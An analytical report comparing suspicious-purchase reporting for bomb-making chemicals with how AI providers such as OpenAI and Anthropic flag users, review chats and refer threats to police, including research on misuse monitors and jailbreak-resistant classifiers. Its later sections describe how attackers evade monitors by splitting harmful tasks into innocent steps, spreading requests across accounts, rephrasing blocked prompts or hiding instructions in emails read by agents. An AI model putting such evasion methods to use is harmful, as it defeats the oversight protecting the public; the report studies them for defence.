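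After the attack, PST did the work it had not done in 2010 and contacted 139 people who had come up in its inquiries into chemical purchases, 29 of them from the customs list. Twelve caused some concern. Five of these were interested in fireworks and similar effects, one was making drugs, one was running a business, and two were mentally unstable. PST paid special attention to two people it suspected of buying chemicals for explosives, and one of them went into custody. Both were on the original customs list. The list therefore contained leads worth following, though Breivik would not have looked like one.

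### Purchases that raised no alarm

No store reported Najibullah Zazi's precursor purchases in Colorado in 2009. According to the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2014 report on surveillance, investigators found him because the National Security Agency was monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan and intercepted a message from Zazi asking for advice. Investigators might not have looked for him if he had not needed that advice.

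On 17 May 2025, a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injured four other people. Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying him. They alleged that Park had sent Bartkus a large amount of a precursor and paid for more shortly before the attack. Park died in custody that June, so the case never went to trial.

The complaint against Park also cites records from an AI chat application. Prosecutors say these show that in January 2025, a few days before Park came to stay with him, Bartkus looked for information about producing powerful explosions. Investigators used the records after the attack, much as the FBI had used the security tapes in Colorado. It is unclear from the charges how much the chatbot's answers helped or whether the provider had noticed anything.

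If the prosecutors were right, anyone who sold the chemical to Park had no reason to know about Bartkus. The AI provider had Bartkus's questions but probably no information about the deliveries. Bartkus asked them nearly four months before the bombing, so a referral standard based on imminent risk might not have covered the questions.

### Why the cases give no detection rate

Businesses raised the alarm in two of these five plots, but five cases can't show how often businesses notice bomb plots in general. These cases are well known because they ended in a trial, an inquiry or an explosion, and nobody has a list of all the others.

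Suppose that 20 people in a country set out to build a bomb and sellers report five of them. Police arrest all five, and the trials make the news. Of the other 15, three carry out attacks, two are found through intelligence work, and ten give up without anyone finding out. A researcher who collected every known case would find ten, half of them reported by sellers, although sellers reported only a quarter of all 20. The error can also go the other way if police deal with most reports by quietly warning people off, because few successes will then reach a court and the known cases will be mostly failures.

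It is also unclear what to count. Aldawsari's case is a success for reporting if plots are counted, but it looks worse if purchases are counted, because two earlier orders for important ingredients went through. Operation Crevice is a success if reporting the fertiliser is enough, but no report revealed the plot. Breivik's name reached the right agency, but on a list of payments rather than in a seller's report.

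A better estimate would come from taking plots that the authorities discovered without help from sellers and counting how many of them a business had also reported. Zazi's plot would count as a miss and Khyam's as a hit, if a storage depot counts as a relevant business. With 50 such plots instead of two, the share of hits would be a rough detection rate. It would still be too high if careless plotters are easier for both intelligence agencies and shop staff to notice, which seems likely. Much of the information would also be secret, as the blacked-out passages in the parliamentary review of Operation Crevice suggest.

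### The European and American reviews

Audits avoid part of this problem because they look at how sellers and inspectors behave in general. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) summarises an evaluation of the EU's first regulation on explosives precursors, which had applied since September 2014. The evaluation found the regulation effective overall in limiting what the public could buy. Member states also said they were receiving more reports of suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts.

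Yet attackers continued to obtain precursors. The Commission wrote that homemade explosives had been used in the "vast majority" of terrorist attacks in the EU, and its examples run from Madrid in 2004 to Parsons Green in 2017. The Madrid attack and the 2005 London attack predate the regulation, so they are not evidence against it. The later attacks are more relevant, but they do not show how many there would have been without the rules.

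The evaluation is more convincing about the system's weaknesses. Under the first regulation, a member state could ban the public from buying a restricted chemical, require a licence, or, for some chemicals, only require the seller to register the sale. The Commission concluded that registration neither deterred nor prevented criminals from buying. It had reports of criminals looking for chemicals in countries with looser rules, or online, where sellers did not always apply the regulation. Companies could buy chemicals they had no professional need for. Some attackers had also developed new recipes, at least partly to get around the restrictions.

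The EU dropped the registration option in the 2019 regulation and added the checks on business customers.

Many sellers did not comply with the first regulation. Some did not know about their obligations, and some did not check whether they were complying. Several duties were unclear, and some member states did not carry out systematic inspections. Poor enforcement could explain some of the regulation's failures, so it is hard to say how well the rules would have worked if everyone had followed them.

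The newer evaluation, which covers the 2019 regulation, should have better data. In June 2020, before most of the new rules applied, the European Commission adopted a monitoring programme that sets out which data to collect and how often. The Commission held a public consultation for the evaluation between March and June 2025. The most useful result would be a breakdown of what happened after each report.

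In the United States, the National Academies' 2018 study had the different task of comparing possible strategies before the government chose one. The committee did not have enough data for a full analysis of costs and benefits, so it relied largely on qualitative comparisons. It recommended concentrating on retail sales, especially online, where federal controls were weakest. It also recommended more support for voluntary measures and a more rigorous study of specific rules by the Department of Homeland Security. Voluntary outreach had worked in Aldawsari's case, but the committee was right to ask for further study, because one success is weak evidence for a national policy.

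### What a rising count can mean

When member states reported an increase in suspicious transactions, the Commission could reasonably infer that more sellers knew about their duty to report, but not that sellers were catching more bomb-makers. Most reports concern honest customers, so the total mainly reflects how sellers treat them.

The table uses invented numbers to show this. In the first year, the public makes 100,000 honest purchases and sellers report 0.2% of them. Attackers make 20 purchases and sellers report a quarter of those.

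| What changes | Honest purchases reported | Attackers' purchases reported | Total reports | Attackers' purchases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 5 | 205 | 15 |
| Sellers become twice as likely to report anyone | 400 | 10 | 410 | 10 |
| Sellers become more nervous but no better at spotting attackers | 400 | 5 | 405 | 15 |
| The law covers twice as many honest purchases | 400 | 5 | 405 | 15 |
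| Attackers make twice as many purchases | 200 | 10 | 210 | 30 |

The total number of reports roughly doubles in three of the four cases, but only one of these increases means that sellers are missing fewer attackers. When the danger doubles, the total hardly changes. A ministry that watched only the total would welcome a rise caused by shopkeepers becoming more nervous, and might not notice an increase in bomb-making.

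The Norwegian lists show how much reporting depends on the person doing it. In October 2010, customs sent PST a list of eight people who had imported the monitored chemicals over the previous 20 months. The December list had 41 names, a February list had more than 20, and a May list had one. The December list was so long because one official had thought to search the payments register, and nothing suggests that the threat had grown since October.

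Comparisons between countries have the same weakness, even after adjusting for the size of each country's chemical industry. Under the first EU regulation, a shop in a country with a ban might simply tell a private customer that the product was not for sale, while a shop elsewhere had to decide whether a permitted buyer seemed suspicious. Authorities may also count differently. For example, some may add thefts to suspicious sales, or treat two shops' reports about one customer as a single case.

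Test purchases measure more directly how often sellers recognise a suspicious buyer. An inspector or journalist visits a sample of shops, behaves in a way that official guidance describes as suspicious, and records what happens. The organiser also needs the police to cooperate, because the buyer can see whether a shop refuses the sale but not whether it reports the attempt afterwards.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of the reporting rate. If four out of 40 shops report the buyer, the estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. A journalist who buys a restricted product at three shops has shown that such purchases are possible, but not how common they are. A test also measures only how sellers react to the behaviour in the script. Zazi gave a strange answer when an employee asked about his purchases, but PST thought that Breivik would have seemed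 unremarkable in an interview. A test with a nervous buyer therefore doesn't measure how many sellers would notice a calm buyer whose farm makes the purchase plausible.

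## What AI providers monitor and report now

A European shop that suspects a customer of making a bomb must tell the authorities within a day, while an AI provider with the same suspicion mostly decides for itself what to do. The main exception is child sexual abuse material, which American companies must report by law. Providers have written their own rules for threats of violence. OpenAI has described its process, from first flagging a conversation to notifying the police, in enough detail for an outsider to follow.

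### From a flagged conversation to the police

In April 2026, OpenAI described its process for monitoring ChatGPT, which begins with software that analyses what users write and how they behave. The software includes classifiers, which sort text into categories such as threats and ordinary talk. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images.

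When the software flags an account or a conversation, a trained reviewer considers the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because a sentence that looks like a threat may belong to a short story. The reviewer can then dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or pass the case on for closer study.

OpenAI may not have enough human reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. A backlog is especially dangerous when messages contain threats, because reviewers may read them too late to prevent harm.

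OpenAI immediately cuts off a user who commits a serious enough breach of its rules. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI doesn't report most of these cases to the police, including most bans for violence. In contrast, a European chemical seller that refuses a suspicious purchase must still report the attempt.

OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases more deeply, with staff assessing the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, it notifies the police, even if the user has not mentioned all three of a target, a weapon and a time.

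That flexibility is fairly new. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes the 2025 rule, under which reviewers could report a person they judged to be an imminent threat to others. The risk must still be imminent, but OpenAI now accepts less explicit evidence of it. Outsiders cannot tell how explicit the evidence must be, because OpenAI has not published the structured criteria.

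On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced further measures, some of which apply before it bans an account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons.

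The restrictions on past attacks work like a limit on chemical sales, because nobody has to guess the user's purpose. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that they apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". The decision to end a chat, however, depends on a judgement about the user, and OpenAI has not defined the warning signs. Ending the chat may interrupt someone who is becoming more dangerous, but it also leaves reviewers with less to read when they decide whether to call the police.

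### Two referrals by Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also combines automated flags with human review and sometimes calls the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases from this year.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking. By early September, police had not arrested or charged him.

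Six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a review team read them because they were so severe, and the company reported her. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

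Both users named a target and a weapon, so OpenAI would probably have reported them too. The cases therefore do not show what Anthropic would do with a vaguer threat. Brinsa objects that users can learn from Anthropic's policies what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly or by what standard. The San Francisco case illustrates the problem, because Anthropic took more than three days to call the police about a threat to its own staff. Perhaps nobody saw the message over the weekend, or perhaps reviewers spent the time investigating it. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right, and each calls for a different remedy.

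Brinsa reports that Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno published a paper in November 2026 on what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public about violent content. Meta complicates any comparison because it has released open-weight models, and it has no conversations to flag when people run their own copies.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded 25 others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

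The first steps of the process had worked. In June 2025, OpenAI's software detected the account, a human reviewer examined it, and OpenAI banned it for breaking the company's rules. Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions* cites the Wall Street Journal's finding that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days.

Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that some OpenAI employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company to alert Canadian police. OpenAI's policy required signs of "credible and imminent planning" for a report to police, and the company concluded that the messages showed none. Canadian privacy law allows but does not require companies to disclose personal information when they believe there is a risk of significant harm.

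The failure at this point was in the referral threshold or in how OpenAI applied it. The decision is hard to defend in hindsight, but the reviewers did not know what would happen, and they presumably saw other accounts with violent scenarios. Suppose OpenAI bans 5,000 people a year for conversations like these, and one of them later kills somebody. If the threshold were low enough to catch that person, OpenAI would also send the police 4,999 other names. The real number of similar bans is not public, so nobody outside the company can judge whether a lower threshold would have been reasonable. Sharon Bauer, a privacy lawyer interviewed by Q107, thought a standard below "imminent" would stigmatise innocent people, but accepted that too high a standard might have missed a genuine threat here.

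The ban failed too, because the shooter had a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but it did not find this account until the shooter's name became public. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, on 26 February. O'Leary did not say when the shooter used the second account or what the shooter wrote there. If those messages resembled the earlier ones, the software that looks for violent content also failed, not only the system for detecting returning users.

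OpenAI may have missed another chance to refer the account between the ban and the shooting. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had refined its referral criteria with outside experts "several months ago", and that under the new protocol it would refer the June account if it discovered it today. If the new criteria were in place before February, OpenAI could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned for violence. O'Leary did not mention such a review in the letter. A company that lowers its referral threshold has good reason to review at least its most worrying old cases, because the people involved may still pose a threat.

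OpenAI also seems to have lacked a ready contact in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force investigating the shooting. On 11 February, in a meeting scheduled weeks earlier, company officials and a representative of the British Columbia government discussed opening a Canadian office. According to the province, the officials did not mention that OpenAI might have evidence about the shooting. It is unclear whether they knew about the account. The next day, OpenAI asked the province how to contact the RCMP. AI providers should have police contacts in place before an emergency.

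In the letter, O'Leary promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the software's thresholds. These commitments fairly closely match what went wrong. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points out that OpenAI's account of its safety process, published a few days later, did not mention Tumbler Ridge. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal article from May about employees who had raised alarms over the company's failures to report violence.

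It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, said that OpenAI had the opportunity to alert the authorities and potentially prevent it. The police would have received a report about violent scenarios eight months before the attack, and its value would have depended on what they found when they followed it up. Searches exposed Khalid Aldawsari in Texas, although an early visit to Anders Breivik would probably have achieved little. Canadian investigators are still examining the shooter's access to weapons at home and the mental health support available to her.

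### What police receive

A referral has to reach an officer who can act on it, and in a 2026 Florida case it did so indirectly. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese article based on USA Today reporting, a 25-year-old man began writing to ChatGPT in March about a recent breakup. He soon threatened to rape and kill his former girlfriend, and wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office.

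Deputies checked that the woman was safe and learned that he had been harassing her by phone, text message and social media. She had saved many screenshots. They arrested him that month, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, in return for eight years' probation and no prison sentence. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that he had told ChatGPT he owned several guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none.

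This case shows how a second source of evidence can make an uncertain report much stronger. The man's messages to ChatGPT might have been fantasy, but the woman's screenshots showed that he was already pursuing her. But if he made the threat in March, as Park's account indicates, his own deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the file. It is unclear from the articles how much of that time OpenAI took and how much the FBI took.

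*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest in Brazil of a 36-year-old farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on condition that he wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty, and the outcome is still uncertain. OpenAI has cited the case as an example of a referral making a difference. That may prove correct, but the report may instead have led to an innocent man spending almost two months in custody.

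His lawyer also complains that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The deputy who read the Florida file noticed the same omission. The replies could be important because a user who writes "then I shoot him" may be continuing a story that the chatbot began, or answering its question about what the character does next. They would also show whether the chatbot encouraged a dangerous plan. A suspicious use report without them shows the user's behaviour but leaves out any failure of the provider's own system, which would belong in an incident report.

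### What the published figures show

OpenAI's figures cover several kinds of contact with the authorities, and they differ enormously in size.

| What OpenAI counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals to law enforcement | July to September 2026 | More than 200 |
| Child safety reports to the US clearing house | January to June 2026 | 126,597 |
| Government requests for account details and other non-content data | January to June 2026 | 620 |
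| Government requests for the content of conversations | January to June 2026 | 146 |
| Emergency requests from governments | January to June 2026 | 28 |

More than 200 referrals in a quarter is about 15 a week. In the earlier example, a chat service of OpenAI's size reported about 12,000 innocent users a week. OpenAI's reviewers must therefore be much more selective, or its software must flag far fewer people. Either would reduce false reports, but could also mean that OpenAI misses more of the dangerous users, as it did in June 2025.

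Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and no breakdown by country, type of threat or result. Without earlier figures, it is unclear whether the total rose or fell after Tumbler Ridge. A rise could have come from looser criteria or from more people using ChatGPT to plan violence.

Child abuse reports are much more common. In the United States, companies send them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which reviews them and forwards them to the police. The latest figure in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* works out at about 700 reports a day, or more than 300 for every referral to law enforcement. A legal duty to report explains part of this difference. The evidence also differs, because child abuse images are illegal whatever the user intended and software can recognise known ones by their digital fingerprints, whereas a reviewer who reads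 a violent message has to guess what the writer will do.

The NCMEC figure counts reports rather than offenders. OpenAI explains that it may file several reports about the same user or image, and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports. According to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, a rise can also reflect a change in a company's software or reporting criteria. Europe's rising count of suspicious chemical purchases was similarly hard to interpret.

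Government requests start with the police, who already have a suspect and ask the provider for data. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 224 requests for non-content data, 75 for content and ten in emergencies. It disclosed data in response to 62 of the content requests but only one of the emergency requests. By the first half of 2026, the number of requests in each category had roughly doubled or tripled.

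OpenAI's policy on police requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires a warrant or an equivalent order before the company shows American police the content of a conversation. OpenAI can disclose data without one in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but police who ask for this must explain why they have no time to get a court order. The policy gives users some protection from police requests, but it does not cover referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative, where no judge reviews the evidence first.

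The providers also publish threat reports on networks of users they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contains seven case studies: two scams, four covert influence operations and one apparent attempt to gather information about Americans. None concerns a lone user planning violence or someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) covers a single operation built around a supposed think tank.

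A total of these cases would mean little, because they vary in size and the companies choose which ones to publish. One case may involve a single account, while another, a romance scam probably run from Cambodia, involved a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and a customer who used OpenAI's programming interface. The details in the reports are more useful. Some of these scammers revealed what they were doing by asking ChatGPT for tax advice and stating their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI inferred from their messages that they were probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, but it could not check their claims.

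The most useful missing figures are how many serious investigations OpenAI conducts and how many accounts it bans for violence before it decides which cases to refer. Two hundred referrals from 400 serious investigations would suggest that investigators usually found a real danger. If the 200 came from 40,000 bans for violence, that would suggest that many people lost an account over violent messages without anyone outside the company ever checking on them. Brian McQuinn, a researcher at the University of Regina, told Q107 that he wanted to know how many people chatbot and social media companies had removed for threatening harm, and whether anyone had followed up in the real world.

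OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data and anonymised examples from the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing any particular figures. The number of bans for violence, the number of deeper investigations and the typical delay before a referral would be a good start. The police would have to supply the outcomes of referrals, because OpenAI may never learn what happened to a person it reported.

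Even then, the figures would not include attackers whom the software never flagged. Estimating their number would require applying the method suggested earlier for bomb plots to attackers whom the police discovered by other means. Tumbler Ridge would count as a case that the company detected but failed to refer. Only the police or a regulator could get this information from every company.

### Identity checks and vetted access

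The checks on ordinary ChatGPT users have little in common with know-your-customer duties in the chemical trade. OpenAI's software estimates whether a user is under 18 and gives likely teenagers a more restricted service. Adults it mistakes for teenagers can prove their age through Persona, an outside verification company. The Persona check affects only these adults, and it provides some information about who they are but none about what they intend to do.

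The closest equivalent to vetting a chemical buyer is controlling access to models with stronger abilities in cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable has strong safeguards in both fields and is open to everyone. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, presumably because Fable's safeguards would interfere with some of their work.

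The arrangement resembles the European rule that lets hairdressers buy stronger products than the public can. But the law requires every chemical seller to ask about the customer's identity, business and intended use, whereas Anthropic sets its own conditions, and other providers can set looser ones or none.

Vetting should make dangerous users rarer among those with access, and safeguards elsewhere are then less likely to stop only honest researchers. Monitoring vetted users is still difficult, because much of a security researcher's ordinary work looks like an attack. A declared purpose makes unusual requests easier to notice. If a hospital laboratory has applied for access to study one disease and an employee starts asking about something unrelated, the provider has a reason to ask questions, as a chemical seller does when a regular customer's order suddenly changes. But approving an organisation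 does not show that all its employees are trustworthy, and someone could steal an approved account.

Paying for a business service is much weaker evidence of good faith, because fraudsters treat a subscription as another business expense. The Cambodian scam network used OpenAI's programming interface to automate conversations with its victims.

### Sharing between companies

A user can easily spread requests over several chatbots, just as a buyer can visit several shops. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the people behind its cases increasingly appeared to use more than one AI model. Some may simply have preferred one model for text and another for video. Either way, each provider saw only part of what they were doing.

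OpenAI's February 2026 threat report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and described the use of locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back, and it lost this source of information when it banned the account.

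OpenAI publishes its threat reports partly so that other companies can recognise similar activity. Another provider can learn from them what a romance scam looks like, but they come out too late to warn it about a particular person who may be dangerous this week. Companies also work together through industry bodies. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) names two, the Frontier Model Forum, which brings together leading AI developers, and the Tech Coalition, which works on child safety. The Tech Coalition runs Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about accounts that break their child safety rules. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, links to Lantern to support its point that combating online predators takes many organisations.

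Child protection has another advantage, because companies all send their reports to NCMEC. If two services report the same person for uploading illegal images, NCMEC may be able to connect the reports. The FBI could sometimes do the same for violence, since it received the referrals in the Florida and Brazilian cases. But providers don't disclose most bans for violence to anyone outside the company, so a person whom two providers have banned for violent messages may look like a first offender to each and be unknown to the police.

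In her letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary offered to work with the rest of the industry on best practices for referring users to the police. Common standards would make it less likely that one provider reports a threat that another ignores. But providers would still have to share names to learn that a user had just lost an account elsewhere, and one reviewer's mistake could then shut an innocent person out of several services at once.

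## How well software and reviewers recognise dangerous patterns

Software chooses which conversations an AI provider's reviewers see. If it judges one message at a time, it may miss a harmful task split across several innocent-looking requests. Since 2025, research teams have tested how much it helps to give the software more information.

### Judging messages together

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, used simulated conversations between a user and an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email. The user led the agent through a harmful task in steps in 582 conversations, and the steps were harmless in another 583. One monitor rated only the agent's latest message, while another considered the whole conversation so far.

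In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested software that uses an account's history. They simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. The dangerous users' requests came from questions that well-guarded models refuse, and the harmless users' from questions that such models answer. The software kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model judge them together.

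Attackers can also open several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built software that groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model examine a group once enough suspicious signs have built up. They hid simulated cyberattacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations.

| What the wider monitor covered | Narrower monitor | Wider monitor | False alarms | Cost of the wider monitor |
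|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 78% caught | 96% caught | Up to 10% of harmless conversations for both | Rereads the conversation at every message |
| One account's history | Ranking score 0.71 | Ranking score 0.86 | Vary with the chosen threshold | One extra model call per request |
| Several accounts, with 10 times as much harmless traffic | 75% of attacks caught | 81–87% caught | 2.7% of harmless conversations; 2.4–3.1% for the wider monitor | Little extra delay for about 99% of requests |
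| Several accounts, with 100 times as much harmless traffic | 55% caught | 66% caught | 1.5% for both | Little extra delay for about 99% of requests |

The ranking score is the chance that the software rates a randomly chosen dangerous case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1.

The wider monitor did better in every test, but the gains are modest when attackers are rare. In the first test, a flag from the narrower monitor multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by about eight, and one from the wider monitor by about ten. The account-history result also depended on a capable model. With a smaller one, the score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, and false alarms became a bigger problem when dangerous requests made up less of a user's history. In the third test, an attack counted as caught if the software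 blocked any one of its harmful requests, however late.

Recognising a dangerous pattern can require combining evidence from separate sessions. In 2025, for example, Anthropic uncovered a hacking campaign against thirty targets this way, according to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues.

Software can also monitor the AI model's internal calculations as it produces an answer. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small program to do this, using more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work. It caught 93.1% of the harmful pieces in a test, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The team set both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions. The program slowed the main model's output by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra processor. Constant monitoring looks practical with so little slowdown, but a false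 alarm rate of up to 5% is far too high for automatic reports to the police.

Results from one kind of misuse may not hold for another. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that all four monitors it tested were worse at catching harmful tasks carried out on a computer than at catching plainly malicious prompts.

An account's history may be harder to disguise than its messages. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) found that a detector using only account details, such as age and profile, identified automated social media accounts about as well as one that also used the text of their posts. The account details still worked after the researchers rewrote the bots' posts to resemble human ones, while a detector that used only the text became much worse. But a person planning an attack may have an old, ordinary account.

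### What an alarm means

A monitor built to stop harm may be a poor trigger for a report. Pramod and colleagues measured whether a monitor's first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The monitor that considered whole conversations caught 96% of the harmful ones, but its first alarm fell within that window in only 17%. Most of the mistimed alarms came too early. An early alarm may help block a user, but reviewers who open the case may find little to justify a report.

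The monitors also often flagged conversations in which the agent refused to help. Pramod and colleagues count some of these as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. The user's attempt could still matter for a suspicious use report, as an attempted purchase does under the EU's chemical rules. A provider that wants software for both blocking and reporting should therefore test it separately for each.

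The harmful instruction may not have come from the user. In another part of the experiment, it was hidden in material the agent came across, such as an email. A monitor that judged the intent of the tasks was barely better than chance at detecting this, scoring 0.52, while one that judged the agent's actions scored 0.985. However, a harmful action doesn't show who wanted it, so a reviewer needs to find the source of the instruction before reporting a user who may be a victim.

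### Chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic uses classifiers based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block. The example constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers requests for help getting controlled chemicals, diverting them from laboratories or evading suppliers' checks. The classifier is therefore meant to recognise some of the same people that chemical sellers try to recognise, possibly before those people try to buy anything.

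The first version reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill* (2026). It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer system for screening queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A first check, which takes very little computing, covers all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. During a month-long trial on live traffic from December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. The stronger classifier therefore cleared more than 99% of the queries sent to it. *Exstill* cites an Anthropic estimate that this kind of screening adds only about 1% to computing costs.

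The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% probably exaggerates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues found that their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The newer system's advantages in cost and resistance to attack are clearer. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. This does not measure the share of real attackers it would catch, because the testers were trying to extract answers to set questions and knew a classifier was screening them.

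OpenAI's monitors have scored quite differently in different tests. CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that in 2025 one monitor blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulation. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* gives 84% for the monitor on another OpenAI product. The first test did not account for users who rephrase a blocked request. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 48% chance of succeeding at least once. But that person would leave dozens of blocked requests in the account's history, which should be much easier to notice than a single one.

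The share of harmless requests that a classifier blocks also depends on how cautious the company wants to be. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to Opus 5, a less capable model, because Fable could give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an update in August cut the number of questions sent to Opus 5 by about 85% in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to Opus 5, so professional researchers could not yet rely on Fable.

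These subjects are hard to divide into safe and dangerous. Making a live vaccine requires growing the germ it protects against, and scientists developed a blood pressure drug by studying snake venom. Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, knowing it would block some harmless work. A police report can be much worse for a user than a blocked question, which is usually an inconvenience. A classifier that knowingly blocks some harmless questions should therefore not trigger reports by itself.

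### Finding patterns without reading chats

Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns across millions of chats without staff reading each one. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how it works. One language model extracts the main request from each chat, leaving out personal details. Clio groups similar chats and discards small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 chats. Another model summarises each remaining group, and a final model checks the summary for anything that could identify a person.

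*Clio* (2024) reports that the system found coordinated misuse, including several accounts generating spam automatically. The system can also reveal a kind of misuse that nobody had thought to look for, which staff could then add to a classifier's rules.

Clio discards small groups of chats, which protects privacy but makes it unsuitable for finding a lone attacker, whose unusual requests are likely to be discarded too. The spammers were easier to find because they produced many similar chats. To act on a suspicious group, Anthropic would also have to trace the chats back to accounts, which would remove the privacy that the summaries gave those users. The summaries may already reveal too much, since *CLIOPATRA* is about ways to extract private information from them.

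The monitor that joined evidence from several accounts keeps suspicious conversations and has a language model compare them, so it can find much smaller groups than Clio can. Staff don't have to read the chats at that stage, but the provider has to store sensitive material about people who may be innocent.

### What attackers say beforehand

When someone states an intention to do harm, reviewers can draw on threat assessment, a method for judging from people's behaviour and communications whether they may carry out a targeted attack. The method grew out of US Secret Service research on attacks against public figures. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* defines "leakage" as telling a third party about an intention to harm a target.

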